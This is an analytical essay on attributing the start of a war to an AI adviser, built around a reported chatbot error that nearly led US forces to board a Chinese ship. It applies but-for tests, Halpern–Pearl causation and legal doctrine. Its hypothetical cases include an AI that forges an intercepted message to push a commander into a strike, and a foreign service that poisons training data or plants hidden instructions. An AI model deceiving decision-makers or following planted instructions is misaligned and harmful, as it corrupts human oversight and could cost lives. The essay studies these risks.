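# Attributing the start of a war to an AI system that advised or persuaded a human

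## What it means to say that an AI system started a war

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, forecast what an adversary will do and compare courses of action. Software that gives facts, predictions or recommendations to a human who makes the final decision is called a decision-support system. If the human decides to open fire, and the software's output was false, slanted or merely persuasive, people may say that the AI started the war. This could be a causal claim, a moral accusation or a legal charge. The blame might also belong to the person who gave the order, the state whose forces obeyed it or the company that built the system. Philosophers, lawyers and historians have long-established ways of settling such questions about people and states, but it is not obvious how any of these methods applies to a machine adviser.

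### The Chinese ship incident

A real case nearly occurred in 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that US forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East, based on an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was then at war with Iran. As Hindustan Times noted in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, that war began over a US vow to keep Iran from having nuclear weapons.

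The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the country's commando units. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear programme components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers habitually treat documents in that format as reliable, as Ynetnews pointed out in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, so the second use of AI made the chatbot's error look more credible.

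The military began to prepare an interception. According to *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, published by the Argentine outlet Perfil, two of CNN's four anonymous sources described armed personnel getting ready to board, and others confirmed that aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then looked harder at the report and learned that a chatbot had helped to produce it. According to The Indian Express, more experienced analysts rechecked the underlying information and caught the mistake. The military called off the operation before anyone boarded.

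Retellings of the CNN story disagree about whether the chatbot or the analyst assembled the evidence that the chatbot misread. In most of them, the chatbot itself combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government holdings. In The Indian Express's version, the analyst gave it that mixture. Apportioning the error between them requires knowing which version is right, because if the analyst chose the evidence, the software went wrong only in interpreting it.

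CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The published accounts omit the ship's name, the exact date, who ordered the interception and who stopped it. The last two omissions are the most serious for a question about responsibility.

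The story became famous for the claim that the report "almost started a war", which is the judgement of one anonymous source. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes both this remark and the description of the report as "entirely false" to one person, while The Indian Express attributes them to two people. The source was predicting what would have followed from a boarding that never took place. For a war to start, the crew would have had to resist or Beijing to retaliate, and one side would have had to escalate. Perfil observed that the public evidence is too thin to show whether the boarding would have led to a clash.

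The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not answer CNN. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Daily Beast for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning and remains committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

Members of Congress took it more seriously. On 21 September, Senator Jack Reed's office announced that he and two fellow Democrats, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wanted the defence and intelligence agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate this episode and a reported AI targeting failure in Iran (news release carried by Targeted News Service). Their letter relied on press reports, and Gulf News noted in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* that nothing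 the senators released independently established either failure. In late October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Trump that the ship incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China" and asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They too cited CNN, so their letter shows how widely people accepted the story but does not independently confirm it.

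### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Lightning and an arsonist can both start a forest fire, but only the arsonist deserves blame. Much of the confusion about machines and wars comes from switching between two uses of "start", one that only identifies a cause and one that also assigns blame.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter (Smuha, 2025), uses an example to separate causing harm from being to blame for it. A scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is responsible in the sense that she played a part in the events that led to the deaths, but few people would condemn her. In a second version, she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, so others may rightly blame or punish her. The chapter also distinguishes role responsibility, which means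 the duties that come with a position. For example, the scientist's job may include checking the tubes for cracks, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one deserves blame for it. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame for an outcome, and it requires understanding and control. The scientist with a fly in her eye had lost control. Someone who did not know that the tube held poison, and had no reason to suspect it, would have lacked understanding. Smuha holds that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, but that the involvement can be indirect. If the scientist drops the tube on someone's orders, the person who gave the orders is both causally and morally responsible for the deaths.

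Legal responsibility is liability under a particular body of law, and its conditions differ between bodies of law. International law can hold a state responsible for what its forces did even if no individual official deserves blame. Criminal liability usually depends on what an individual knew or intended. Civil law can require a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody is shown to have been careless. The same shot may therefore make the state liable under international law while the commander is guilty of no crime and the software company faces a civil lawsuit.

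In the ship incident, the chatbot is a plausible candidate for causal responsibility because, on the published accounts, the alarm began with its false identification. The analyst who asked the question and circulated the answer is also a candidate, as is whoever ordered the preparations. All of them can be causally responsible, since several people and things can each make a difference to one event. For moral responsibility, Smuha's chapter requires that blame or punishment be able to affect the one who receives it, in mind or in body, and holds that present-day artefacts fail this condition. By that standard, only the people involved could be morally responsible. How much blame the analyst deserves would depend on matters nobody has made public, such as how much time there was, what training the command had given, and whether checking the chatbot's answer against the manifest was part of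 the job.

People who hear that an AI started a war, in the sense in which lightning starts fires, may wrongly conclude that the officials who acted on its output are less to blame. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), the political theorist Toni Erskine and the security scholar Steven Miller argue that mistaken beliefs about what these systems are can let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". The opposite mistake is to conclude that a chatbot made no difference because nobody can sensibly blame it, and the poison tube example shows why that reasoning fails.

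### What counts as starting a war

Lawyers apply a comparatively narrow test based on the first unlawful use of force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids member states to threaten or use force in their international relations against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the UN. The Charter uses the word "force" where older treaties used "war", so a state cannot escape the rule by declining to declare war. As exceptions, the Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, or to help defend another, if an armed attack occurs.

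Resolution 3314, in which the UN General Assembly defined aggression in December 1974, comes closest to a legal rule about who started a war. Under Article 2, a state's first use of armed force in violation of the UN Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning evidence that holds unless something outweighs it. The Security Council may still decline to find aggression because of other circumstances, such as when the acts or their consequences were not grave enough. Striking first is therefore not sufficient, since a state that does so with the Council's authority has not violated the Charter, and a brief exchange of fire on a border may be too minor to count. The resolution also lists acts that can qualify whether or not anyone has declared war, including bombardment, blockade and an attack on another state's armed forces or its sea and air fleets.

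The ship incident fits this test awkwardly. Lawyers dispute when boarding a single merchant ship amounts to a use of force under the Charter. States at war have also traditionally claimed a right to stop neutral merchant ships and search them for goods bound for the enemy. The United States was at war with Iran, although no published account gives this ship's destination. If the boarding had gone ahead and a Chinese warship had fired on the American aircraft, a lawyer might have had to argue that the first clear use of force was Chinese, and then address whether China was defending itself. Whether a state can excuse a strike because it relied on false information is a separate question, which depends on the care that international law expects of states before they act.

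A historian asking who started the same war would look further back. The wider sense of the phrase covers whatever brought the fighting about, including plans, provocations, misjudgements and bad intelligence, and more than one answer can be right. The false report would come early in the historian's account even if China had fired the first shot, and the historian would have to mention the chatbot to explain the report.

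Resolution 3314 defines aggression as an act by one state against another, so the claim that an AI system started a war is always false in that branch of law, just as a general or a newspaper cannot be the aggressor. As a historical claim, it may be true, false or exaggerated, depending on how much the system contributed and what else led to the war.

Both inquiries concern a resort to force, meaning a state's decision to begin using armed force, as distinct from how it then fights. The decision and the conduct of the fighting raise separate questions even when they occur in the same month. According to Wilkinson, Raskin and Garcia's letter cited both the ship incident and a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children, as examples of the misuse of AI. The school strike had far worse results, but it concerned the choice of a target in a country that Washington had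 already decided to attack. Boarding the ship would have meant using force against a country with which the United States was not at war.

### Two ways for AI to enter the decision

Erskine and Miller's article introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. They complain that scholars and policymakers have focused mostly on weapons and targeting, and they see two general ways AI could influence a resort to force.

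One case is automated self-defence, in which a system works out and carries out a response on its own, and that response starts the hostilities. Examples include unintended escalation between rival states' autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, and automatic retaliation against a cyber attack. Humans decided earlier to deploy the system and set its limits, but no human decides on the act that starts the conflict.

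The other route is decision support, in which a system offers predictions or recommendations and humans make the final decision about whether and when to use force. Only this route raises the puzzle about advice and persuasion, because only here can a person refuse to act on the system's output. The boundary between the two routes can blur. Someone with four seconds to press a button under a flashing recommendation may be making the decision in name only. Even with more time, automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, can make a person less able to refuse.

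Erskine and Miller hold that AI used for decision support already contributes indirectly to decisions about war, by collecting and analysing intelligence, and they expect it to contribute more directly soon. Its contribution to the ship incident was indirect. An analyst asked a machine about a cargo list, and the answer was passed up through ordinary channels until aircraft took off. Nobody has reported that a president or a minister asked a machine whether to confront China. If the anonymous source's fears were justified, a state can come close to war through decisions that never reach its leaders' deliberations about war.

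### Four test cases

The real incident ended without a shot, so judgements about it have to be partly hypothetical. Four invented cases make the hypotheses specific. In each, a person who could have held fire shoots at a foreign ship that was attacking no one, or orders the shooting, and people die. The cases differ in whether the humans believed something false and in whose purpose, if anyone's, the system's output served.

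The mistaken report case is the ship incident without the last check. A system misidentifies a cargo, an analyst passes the error on in a standard report, and a commander acts on it. The system has no aim of its own. Erskine and Miller would object even to the word "mistake", because a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, predicting which symbol is likely to come next, and does not seek the truth. The example still holds, because it requires only that the output was false and that the analyst and the commander believed it.

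In the argued advice case, the system persuades a leader without saying anything false. The leader asks what to do about a ship that really is carrying weapons components to a hostile state. The system sets out accurate facts and argues that using force now will kill fewer people than a larger war later. The leader compares this argument with what the human advisers recommend, finds it convincing and orders the attack. The reported use of Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company, is a partial parallel. A source who was present told Time that in December 2025, about a month before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Donald Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to a capture. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would celebrate his fall. Nothing in Time's report indicates that Grok directly recommended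 the operation, as the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 noted in *Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat pe Grok cum ar reacționa venezuelenii*, and predicting a favourable reaction is not the same as arguing for force. It is also unclear whether the answer affected the decision.

In the deceiving system case, the system lies to further a goal that a strike would serve. Suppose its operators told it to keep a shipping lane open, and sinking a rival's vessel would help. It fabricates an intercepted message about the vessel's cargo, and the commander believes the message and fires. To the commander, this may look exactly like the mistaken report case, so any difference in responsibility has to come from what happened before the message arrived. Erskine and Miller deny that language models deliberate or exercise judgement, and they see the main danger in leaders who hand over responsibility, worrying less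 about systems that escape human control. One can accept their view of how the models work and still use the case, because it does not require a system with a mind like a person's. It requires only that the system's outputs reliably steer towards the strike, so that if the forged message had failed to persuade the commander, the system would have produced something else.

In the planted advice case, the purpose belongs to a human outside the chain of command. For example, a foreign intelligence service might corrupt the system's training data, or hide instructions in documents the system will read, so that it urges a strike. The leader trusts the advice and gives the order, not knowing that a third party chose the conclusion in advance. No published account of the Chinese ship incident suggests such tampering, but nobody has yet publicly identified the chatbot.

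## Whether the advice made a difference, and how much

The simplest way to test whether a system's advice caused a strike is to ask what would have happened without the advice. Courts have long used this test, and it gives a clear answer in the most straightforward cases. It fails when leaders had several reasons to attack, and it does not measure how much each reason contributed. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed formal definitions of causation to address both problems, though they dispute whether causes can be ranked by size.

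### The but-for test

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume in 1748 and describes the but-for test as perhaps the most common one for causation in civil injury cases. To apply it, one asks whether the injury would still have occurred without the act if everything else had stayed the same.

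In the mistaken report case, suppose the system's error about the cargo was the only reason to suspect the ship. If the system had identified the cargo correctly, the analyst would have had nothing alarming to pass on. If the analyst had compared the answer with the manifest, the commander would not have received a false report. If the commander had held fire, nobody would have died. The system's output, the analyst's report and the commander's order are therefore all but-for causes of the deaths.

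Many other things were also but-for causes, including the route the ship took and the lack of a last check like the one that stopped the real operation in 2026. CNN's sources warned that the US armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. If such guidelines would have caught the error, their absence was a but-for cause too. Anyone who uses this test to say that the AI started the war would also have to accept that the analyst started it.

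People still tend to pick out one cause. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews experiments showing that when an outcome needs several events together, people generally treat the least probable event as the strongest cause. For example, if winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, they give more of the credit to the six. Commanders act on standard intelligence reports every day, whereas a chatbot's invention of a nuclear cargo is unusual. This may be part of why the ship incident became known as a story about AI, although the analyst's failure to check was just as necessary.

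The result also depends on what we assume would have happened without the advice. Without the chatbot, the analyst might have read the manifest correctly, or might have asked a colleague who made the same mistake. The problem is worse in the argued advice case, where the system persuades a leader with accurate facts. If the human advisers knew the same facts and would have made the same argument, the leader might have attacked without the system.

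### When the strike would have happened anyway

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes were each enough to produce it, so that removing any one changes nothing. Halpern gives the example of a forest in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have started the fire. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent.

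Suppose a commander receives two false reports about a ship on the same morning, one from a chatbot and one from a paid informant, and fires on the ship. Either report alone would have been enough to make him fire. The software company and the informant can each truthfully say that the attack would have happened without their report. If both excuses succeed, it follows that the false information did not cause the attack.

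A related problem, which philosophers call pre-emption, arises when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, yet her throw fails the but-for test. Similarly, suppose the chatbot's report arrives on Monday and the commander fires at once, but the informant's tip would have led to the same attack on Tuesday. The report also fails the test.

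When leaders already wanted a war, historians have difficulty telling whether advice contributed to it. The advice and the leaders' existing motives may each have been enough to start the war, or the leaders may have ignored the advice. The but-for test cannot distinguish these cases, because in both the war would have happened without the advice.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

In *Causes and Explanations*, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered a definition of causation meant to handle such cases. They wrote that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual situation but may still depend on it "under certain contingencies", meaning if certain other facts were changed. The forest fire depends on the match if we suppose there was no lightning.

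To make this exact, they use a structural causal model, which is a list of variables and a set of equations showing how some of them depend on others. In the case of the commander with two reports, C is 1 if the chatbot's report arrives and 0 if it does not. I is defined the same way for the informant's report, and F is 1 if the commander fires and 0 if he does not. The equation is F = max(C, I), so the commander fires if at least one report arrives. The dependence runs only one way, because stopping a report can prevent the shot, but stopping the shot has no effect on the reports. To work out what would have happened if the chatbot's report had not arrived, they set C to 0, whatever its actual value, and recalculate F.

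Facts that the model treats as given, such as the war already under way in the region, cannot count as causes within it. Halpern suggests this is one way to understand a distinction lawyers draw between causes and mere conditions, such as the oxygen every forest fire needs.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome only if both happened. There must also be some contingency in which removing the event removes the outcome. To limit which contingencies count, the definition requires that the outcome still occur in that contingency when the event is restored, even if any of the steps between them are reset to what they actually were. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts, so a chatbot's report combined with an irrelevant event does not qualify.

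The chatbot's report passes the test and so counts as a cause. If the informant had stayed silent (I = 0), the commander would have fired if C were 1 and held fire if C were 0. The same reasoning with the two reports swapped shows that the informant's report was also a cause. Neither the company nor the informant can therefore deny causation by pointing to the other.

The safeguard deals with pre-emption. Billy's throw would have mattered if Suzy had not thrown, but his rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw was not a cause. The same reasoning applies to a leader who had already resolved to attack and left the system's memo unread, but who would have read and followed it if undecided. If we remove the resolve and hold fixed that the memo influenced nobody, there is no attack, so the memo was not a cause. If the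 leader did read the memo, and it supplied a reason that would have been enough without the earlier resolve, it was a cause alongside that resolve. An investigator therefore has to find out both what the memo recommended and what the leader did with it.

These verdicts depend on the model. If a model of the broken bottle records who threw but not whose rock hit, Billy's throw counts as a cause. Halpern considers this an advantage because it directs the argument to which model best represents the world, which people already argue about in court. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that this makes judgements of actual causation partly subjective. The definition does not determine which model is better. After a mistaken strike, for example, the software company might treat the chatbot's known error rate as a fixed background condition and the analyst's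 failure to check as the cause, while the analyst's lawyer might treat the heavy workload as fixed and the chatbot's error as the cause.

The definition of actual causation is also unsettled. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls Halpern and Pearl's accounts by far the most influential but notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. The version described here dates from 2005, and Halpern revised it again a decade later.

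### A cabinet of eleven

In Halpern and Pearl's definition, something either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the definition to measure how close a cause came to being decisive. They define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor alone would change the outcome. A factor scores 1 if it was decisive without any other changes, and 0 if it was not a cause. This measures only causal responsibility, and moral responsibility requires more.

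Suppose a cabinet votes 11 to 0 for war, and six votes are needed. No minister's vote passes the but-for test, because the motion would still have carried 10 to 1 if that minister had voted against it. A minister's vote would become decisive only if five colleagues changed sides, making the vote 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each minister scores 1/(k + 1), or 1/6.

Now suppose that an AI adviser persuaded all eleven ministers, and that each would otherwise have voted against war. Without the adviser, the motion would have failed 11 to 0. Nothing else has to change for the adviser to be decisive, so it scores 1. If it had persuaded only four ministers, the motion would still have carried 7 to 4 without it. Two of the other seven would have to change sides before the result depended on the adviser, so k is 2 and it scores 1/3. The table gives the adviser's score for other numbers of ministers.

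| Ministers the adviser won over | Votes for war without the adviser | Other votes that must change (k) | Adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6 or more | 5 or fewer | 0 | 1 |

An adviser shared by several ministers can affect a decision more than any one of them, because each minister controls one vote while the adviser may have swayed many. If eleven ministers each privately asked the same chatbot the same question, a single error could reach all of them, and a unanimous vote that looked like eleven independent judgements would rest on one source. Eleven ministers with separate human staffs could also all be wrong, but usually several people would have to make mistakes.

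The ministers' score of 1/6 comes from a model that contains only the votes. The scores change if the model also includes the adviser that won over four ministers. Removing that adviser counts as one change and takes away four votes. If one more minister then switches sides, any of the remaining six who voted for war without the adviser's help becomes decisive. The seven ministers it did not persuade therefore score 1/3, the same as the adviser, and the four it did persuade score 1/4. The adviser that persuaded everyone still scores higher than the ministers in the fuller model, where none of them scores more than 1/2. Whether an adviser scores higher than the people who voted can thus depend on how the model is built, unless its influence was large enough to decide the vote alone.

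A high score does not mean the adviser is to blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other options the person had. An adviser that wins over all eleven ministers scores 1 whether it uses true facts or a forged message. Chockler and Halpern hold that President Truman was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also means considering what else he could have done.

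They define a separate degree of blame as a person's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the person thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

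The same calculation could apply to the analyst in the mistaken report case. Suppose the analyst believed there was a 2% chance that the chatbot was wrong and that passing on its answer would lead to an attack on a harmless ship. If the report would be decisive in that event, the analyst's degree of blame is 0.02. If the command had circulated a warning that put the chance at 20%, a lawyer could argue that the analyst should have known this, which would raise the degree of blame to 0.2. The chatbot's part in the attack is the same in both calculations. This measure is still narrower than moral blame, because it leaves out the analyst's intentions and alternatives.

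### The probability that the advice was necessary

The cabinet example assumes that someone knows how each minister would have voted without the adviser. Real investigators seldom know this, and may have to estimate it from how often similar leaders attack with and without such advice. One way to do this is to use Pearl's probability of necessity, which *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular factor, given that both occurred.

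Suppose that leaders in comparable crises order a strike 60% of the time when a system advises it and 45% of the time when they receive no such advice. Under two assumptions, the probability of necessity is the difference between the rates divided by the rate with the advice:

(0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

Suppose that 60 of 100 leaders who receive the advice strike, and that 45 of those 60 would have struck anyway. The advice was necessary for the other 15 strikes, so in a trial over one of the 60, there is a 25% chance that the advice was necessary. This falls short of the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts, which requires more than 50%. By this calculation, the advice would meet the standard only if it more than doubled the rate of strikes. Courts have often applied the same doubling test to claims that a product or chemical caused an illness.

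One assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that leaders who receive the advice are otherwise as inclined to strike as those who do not. If aggressive leaders are more likely to consult the system, some of the difference between 45% and 60% comes from the leaders themselves. The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the advice never prevents a strike that would otherwise have happened. This is doubtful for advice about war, since a leader who distrusts the system might become more cautious when it urges an attack.

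Without monotonicity, the same rates are compatible with any probability from 0.25 to about 0.92. At the upper extreme, the advice leads all 55 leaders who would have held fire to strike, and deters 40 of the 45 who would have struck. There are still 60 strikes, but 55 of them depend on the advice. Nobody would expect a real system to have such an effect, but the rates alone cannot rule it out. The 0.25 figure is therefore a minimum, and a company that relied on it to show that its advice was probably not necessary would also have to defend monotonicity.

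Experiments do not remove all of these difficulties. Tian and Pearl describe an invented lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. From these rates, the formula gives a probability of only 0.125 that the drug was necessary for a death. But records of patients who chose for themselves show that everyone who would have died without the drug avoided it. Those who chose the drug and died would therefore have lived without it, so the true probability is 1. Likewise, a trial that gives AI advice to randomly selected officers may give the wrong probability for a president who chose to ask for it. Combining trials with records of voluntary use can narrow the range of possible probabilities, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge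 of the causal structure can narrow it further.

Rates for war are much harder to obtain than rates for drugs. States rarely start wars, and crises differ in so many ways that it is unclear which ones are comparable. Few leaders have decided on war with a chatbot's advice, and governments keep records of such decisions secret. Researchers could randomly assign advice to players in war games, but the players know that nobody will die. Engineers could ask the same chatbot the analyst's question a thousand times, which would show how often it errs but not how often an error leads to an attack. Smaller military decisions may be a better source. The Maritime Executive noted that, according to CNN's sources, errors like the one about the Chinese ship had happened before, so the armed forces may have records of how many false reports reached commanders and how many were caught.

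Tian and Pearl caution that their method works best when the people or things being studied stay much the same between observation and decision, as a patient's genes do. They consider this less plausible in an economy, where outside shocks and other people's actions keep changing the situation. An international crisis changes in the same way. They add that a single probability of necessity is too crude for a process with several stages, such as a chatbot's error passing through an analyst to a commander. A draft order written before the leader saw the advice would probably be better evidence about a particular strike than any rate.

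### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers deny that one cause can be more of a cause than another. In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio points out that people measure a cause's contribution in at least two ways, by how close it came to being necessary and by how close it came to being sufficient. In a bean stew, the black beans are a large ingredient that other beans could have replaced, while the coriander is a small ingredient that nothing else could have replaced. The beans contribute more by the standard of sufficiency and the coriander by that of necessity, and Sartorio sees no principled way to choose between the two standards.

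The two commander examples show the same conflict. When a chatbot and an informant both send false reports and either is enough to make the commander fire, the chatbot's report is sufficient but not necessary. If the commander would fire only on receiving both, the chatbot's report is necessary but not sufficient. The question of which attack the chatbot did more to cause therefore has no single answer. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, but only because it measures how close the report is to being necessary.

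In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) list at least seven families of measures of causal contribution, including closeness in time and the amount of energy transferred, and argue that none should be called the degree of causation. One author may supply the idea for a paper while another writes most of the words, and saying so is more informative than saying who caused more of it. They also argue that no formula can combine the measures into one stable ranking. People who ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism should say what they want to compare. In cases of harm, one can often compare how much damage each person did, or how careless each was, without ranking causes.

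Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, replies that conflicting measures of causal contribution do not show that it is an illusion. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but few people conclude from this that no action is right. Demirtas also answers the objection that if every contribution was necessary, none can be greater than another. If Suzy pours seven gallons into a ten-gallon tank and Timmy pours the remaining three, both were needed, yet Suzy contributed more. The example is less help in ranking the chatbot against the commander, because a false report and an order to fire have no common unit like the gallon.

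Illari and colleagues defend degrees of causation on practical grounds. Baron and colleagues had suggested that people who rate causes on a scale may only be reporting how confident they are. Illari and colleagues answer that people in experiments sometimes say they are completely certain that something was a weak cause. In team contests, people's ratings also closely follow a model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If a cooking team needs only one high score to win and three members achieve it, people rate each of them as less of a cause than they would a lone high scorer. Illari and colleagues accept that different measures can conflict, but argue that a measure can help people decide where to intervene without being the only correct one.

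The two sides disagree less about moral responsibility than their titles suggest. Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas thinks they might, but notes that one can accept degrees of causation without believing this. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a reason to be cautious about linking the two. A voter's score falls as the majority grows, to only 1/501 in a unanimous vote of 1,001 people, but it would be strange if a minister who voted for an unjust war became less guilty by persuading more colleagues to join in.

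The scores are more useful for prevention. If one adviser persuaded all eleven ministers, correcting the adviser would have changed the decision, but correcting a single minister would not have. A government that learned this could require a second, independent source before a vote on war. It could reach the same conclusion without settling whether the adviser was "more of a cause" than the ministers, using only the facts behind the score: how many ministers the adviser persuaded and how many votes the decision needed.

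## Whether a human's free decision ends the adviser's causal role

Chockler and Halpern's measure treats a commander's decision like any other variable, which an investigator can switch on or off to see what changes. By contrast, when an adult freely chooses to do something harmful, English and American criminal lawyers have usually traced the harm back to that choice and no further. By this reasoning, an adviser can make a strike much more likely without causing it.

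### The argument from the intervening act

An intervening act is a later free and informed human act that the law may treat as ending an earlier person's causal role. The argument that a commander's order is an act of this kind has three premises:

1. If a person's act is free, deliberate and informed, nobody else caused it.
2. The commander's order to fire was free, deliberate and informed.
3. The adviser could cause the deaths only by causing the order.

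If all three are true, the adviser did not cause the deaths.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard account of how a free decision ends an earlier person's causal role in *Causation in the Law*. The English Court of Appeal, in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), quoted the key passage from the second edition, in which they write that courts normally relieve the first person of criminal responsibility when a second person makes a "free, deliberate, and informed intervention". The second person must intend to exploit the situation that the first created, and the two must not be acting together. Advice fits these conditions poorly, since an adviser who urges a strike and a commander who carries it out are arguably acting together. Hart and Honoré also discuss advice, threats and lies as ways of giving someone a reason to act, which they distinguish from physical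 causation because it does not depend on general laws.

The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, adopted the principle in 2007 in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had asked Kennedy for something to help him sleep. According to a case note, *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it over. The man injected himself and died. The judges held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes the drug and it kills him.

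The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued that persuading someone to act does not cause the act in the way a stove causes water to boil. Urging a person to do something, or telling them that it will pay or that it is their duty, may make them much more likely to do it, but their choice starts a new chain of causation. Williams added that this holds "within the doctrine of responsibility", which leaves open whether persuasion causes acts in some other sense.

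The judges in *Kennedy* also listed exceptions for people who are children, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, and for decisions that result from duress, necessity, deception or mistake. A decision can count as "informed" even if the person does not foresee its outcome. The man who died knew the drug was heroin and had heard a warning about the danger, but he did not expect it to kill him.

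### Accomplices and innocent agents

If a free choice always ends an earlier person's causal role, someone who talks a friend into murder has not caused the death. Yet few people would want the persuader to go free. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish argued in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that this is why the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity. Courts cannot say that the persuader caused a free act in the way that a spark causes a fire, so they treat the persuader as an accomplice, whose guilt depends on the crime that the friend, called the principal, chose to commit.

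Deception changes this because a deceived person can be an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a harmful act without guilt. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her own small child gave the baby a fatal dose. The court held that the mother was guilty of murder as a principal. Nobody who handled the bottle after her made an informed choice to poison the baby, so no intervening act broke the chain of causation between her and the death.

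A person can be an accomplice only if a principal committed a crime. The judges in *Kennedy* held that the supplier could not be an accomplice to the man's injecting himself, because that was not a crime. Similarly, if a commander commits no crime by firing, nobody can be an accomplice to the firing. Acting through an innocent agent requires a guilty person at the start of the chain. If a chatbot misreads a cargo list and nobody intended the error, there may be no such person.

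### Which kinds of influence leave a decision free and informed

Whether the commander's order counts as an intervening act depends on how the adviser influenced it. The definitions below separate five kinds of influence, although real advice often combines them.

| Influence | What the adviser does | Is the decision free? | Is it informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives accurate facts without urging any action | Yes | Yes, if nothing important is missing |
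| Rational persuasion | Gives accurate facts and reasons for an action, and succeeds only if the listener judges the reasons good | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Manipulation | Steers the choice by exploiting a weakness in the listener's judgement, such as fear, vanity or fatigue | Disputed | Often |
| Deception | Gives the listener a false belief on purpose | Yes | No, if the belief matters to the choice |
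| Coercion | Threatens the listener so seriously that refusing is no longer a reasonable option | No | Usually |

Philosophers disagree more about how to define manipulation than about the other terms in the table. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, and others as a kind of trickery or pressure. The table's definition includes influence that uses only true statements, as when an adviser waits until a president is exhausted and angry before presenting the case for an attack.

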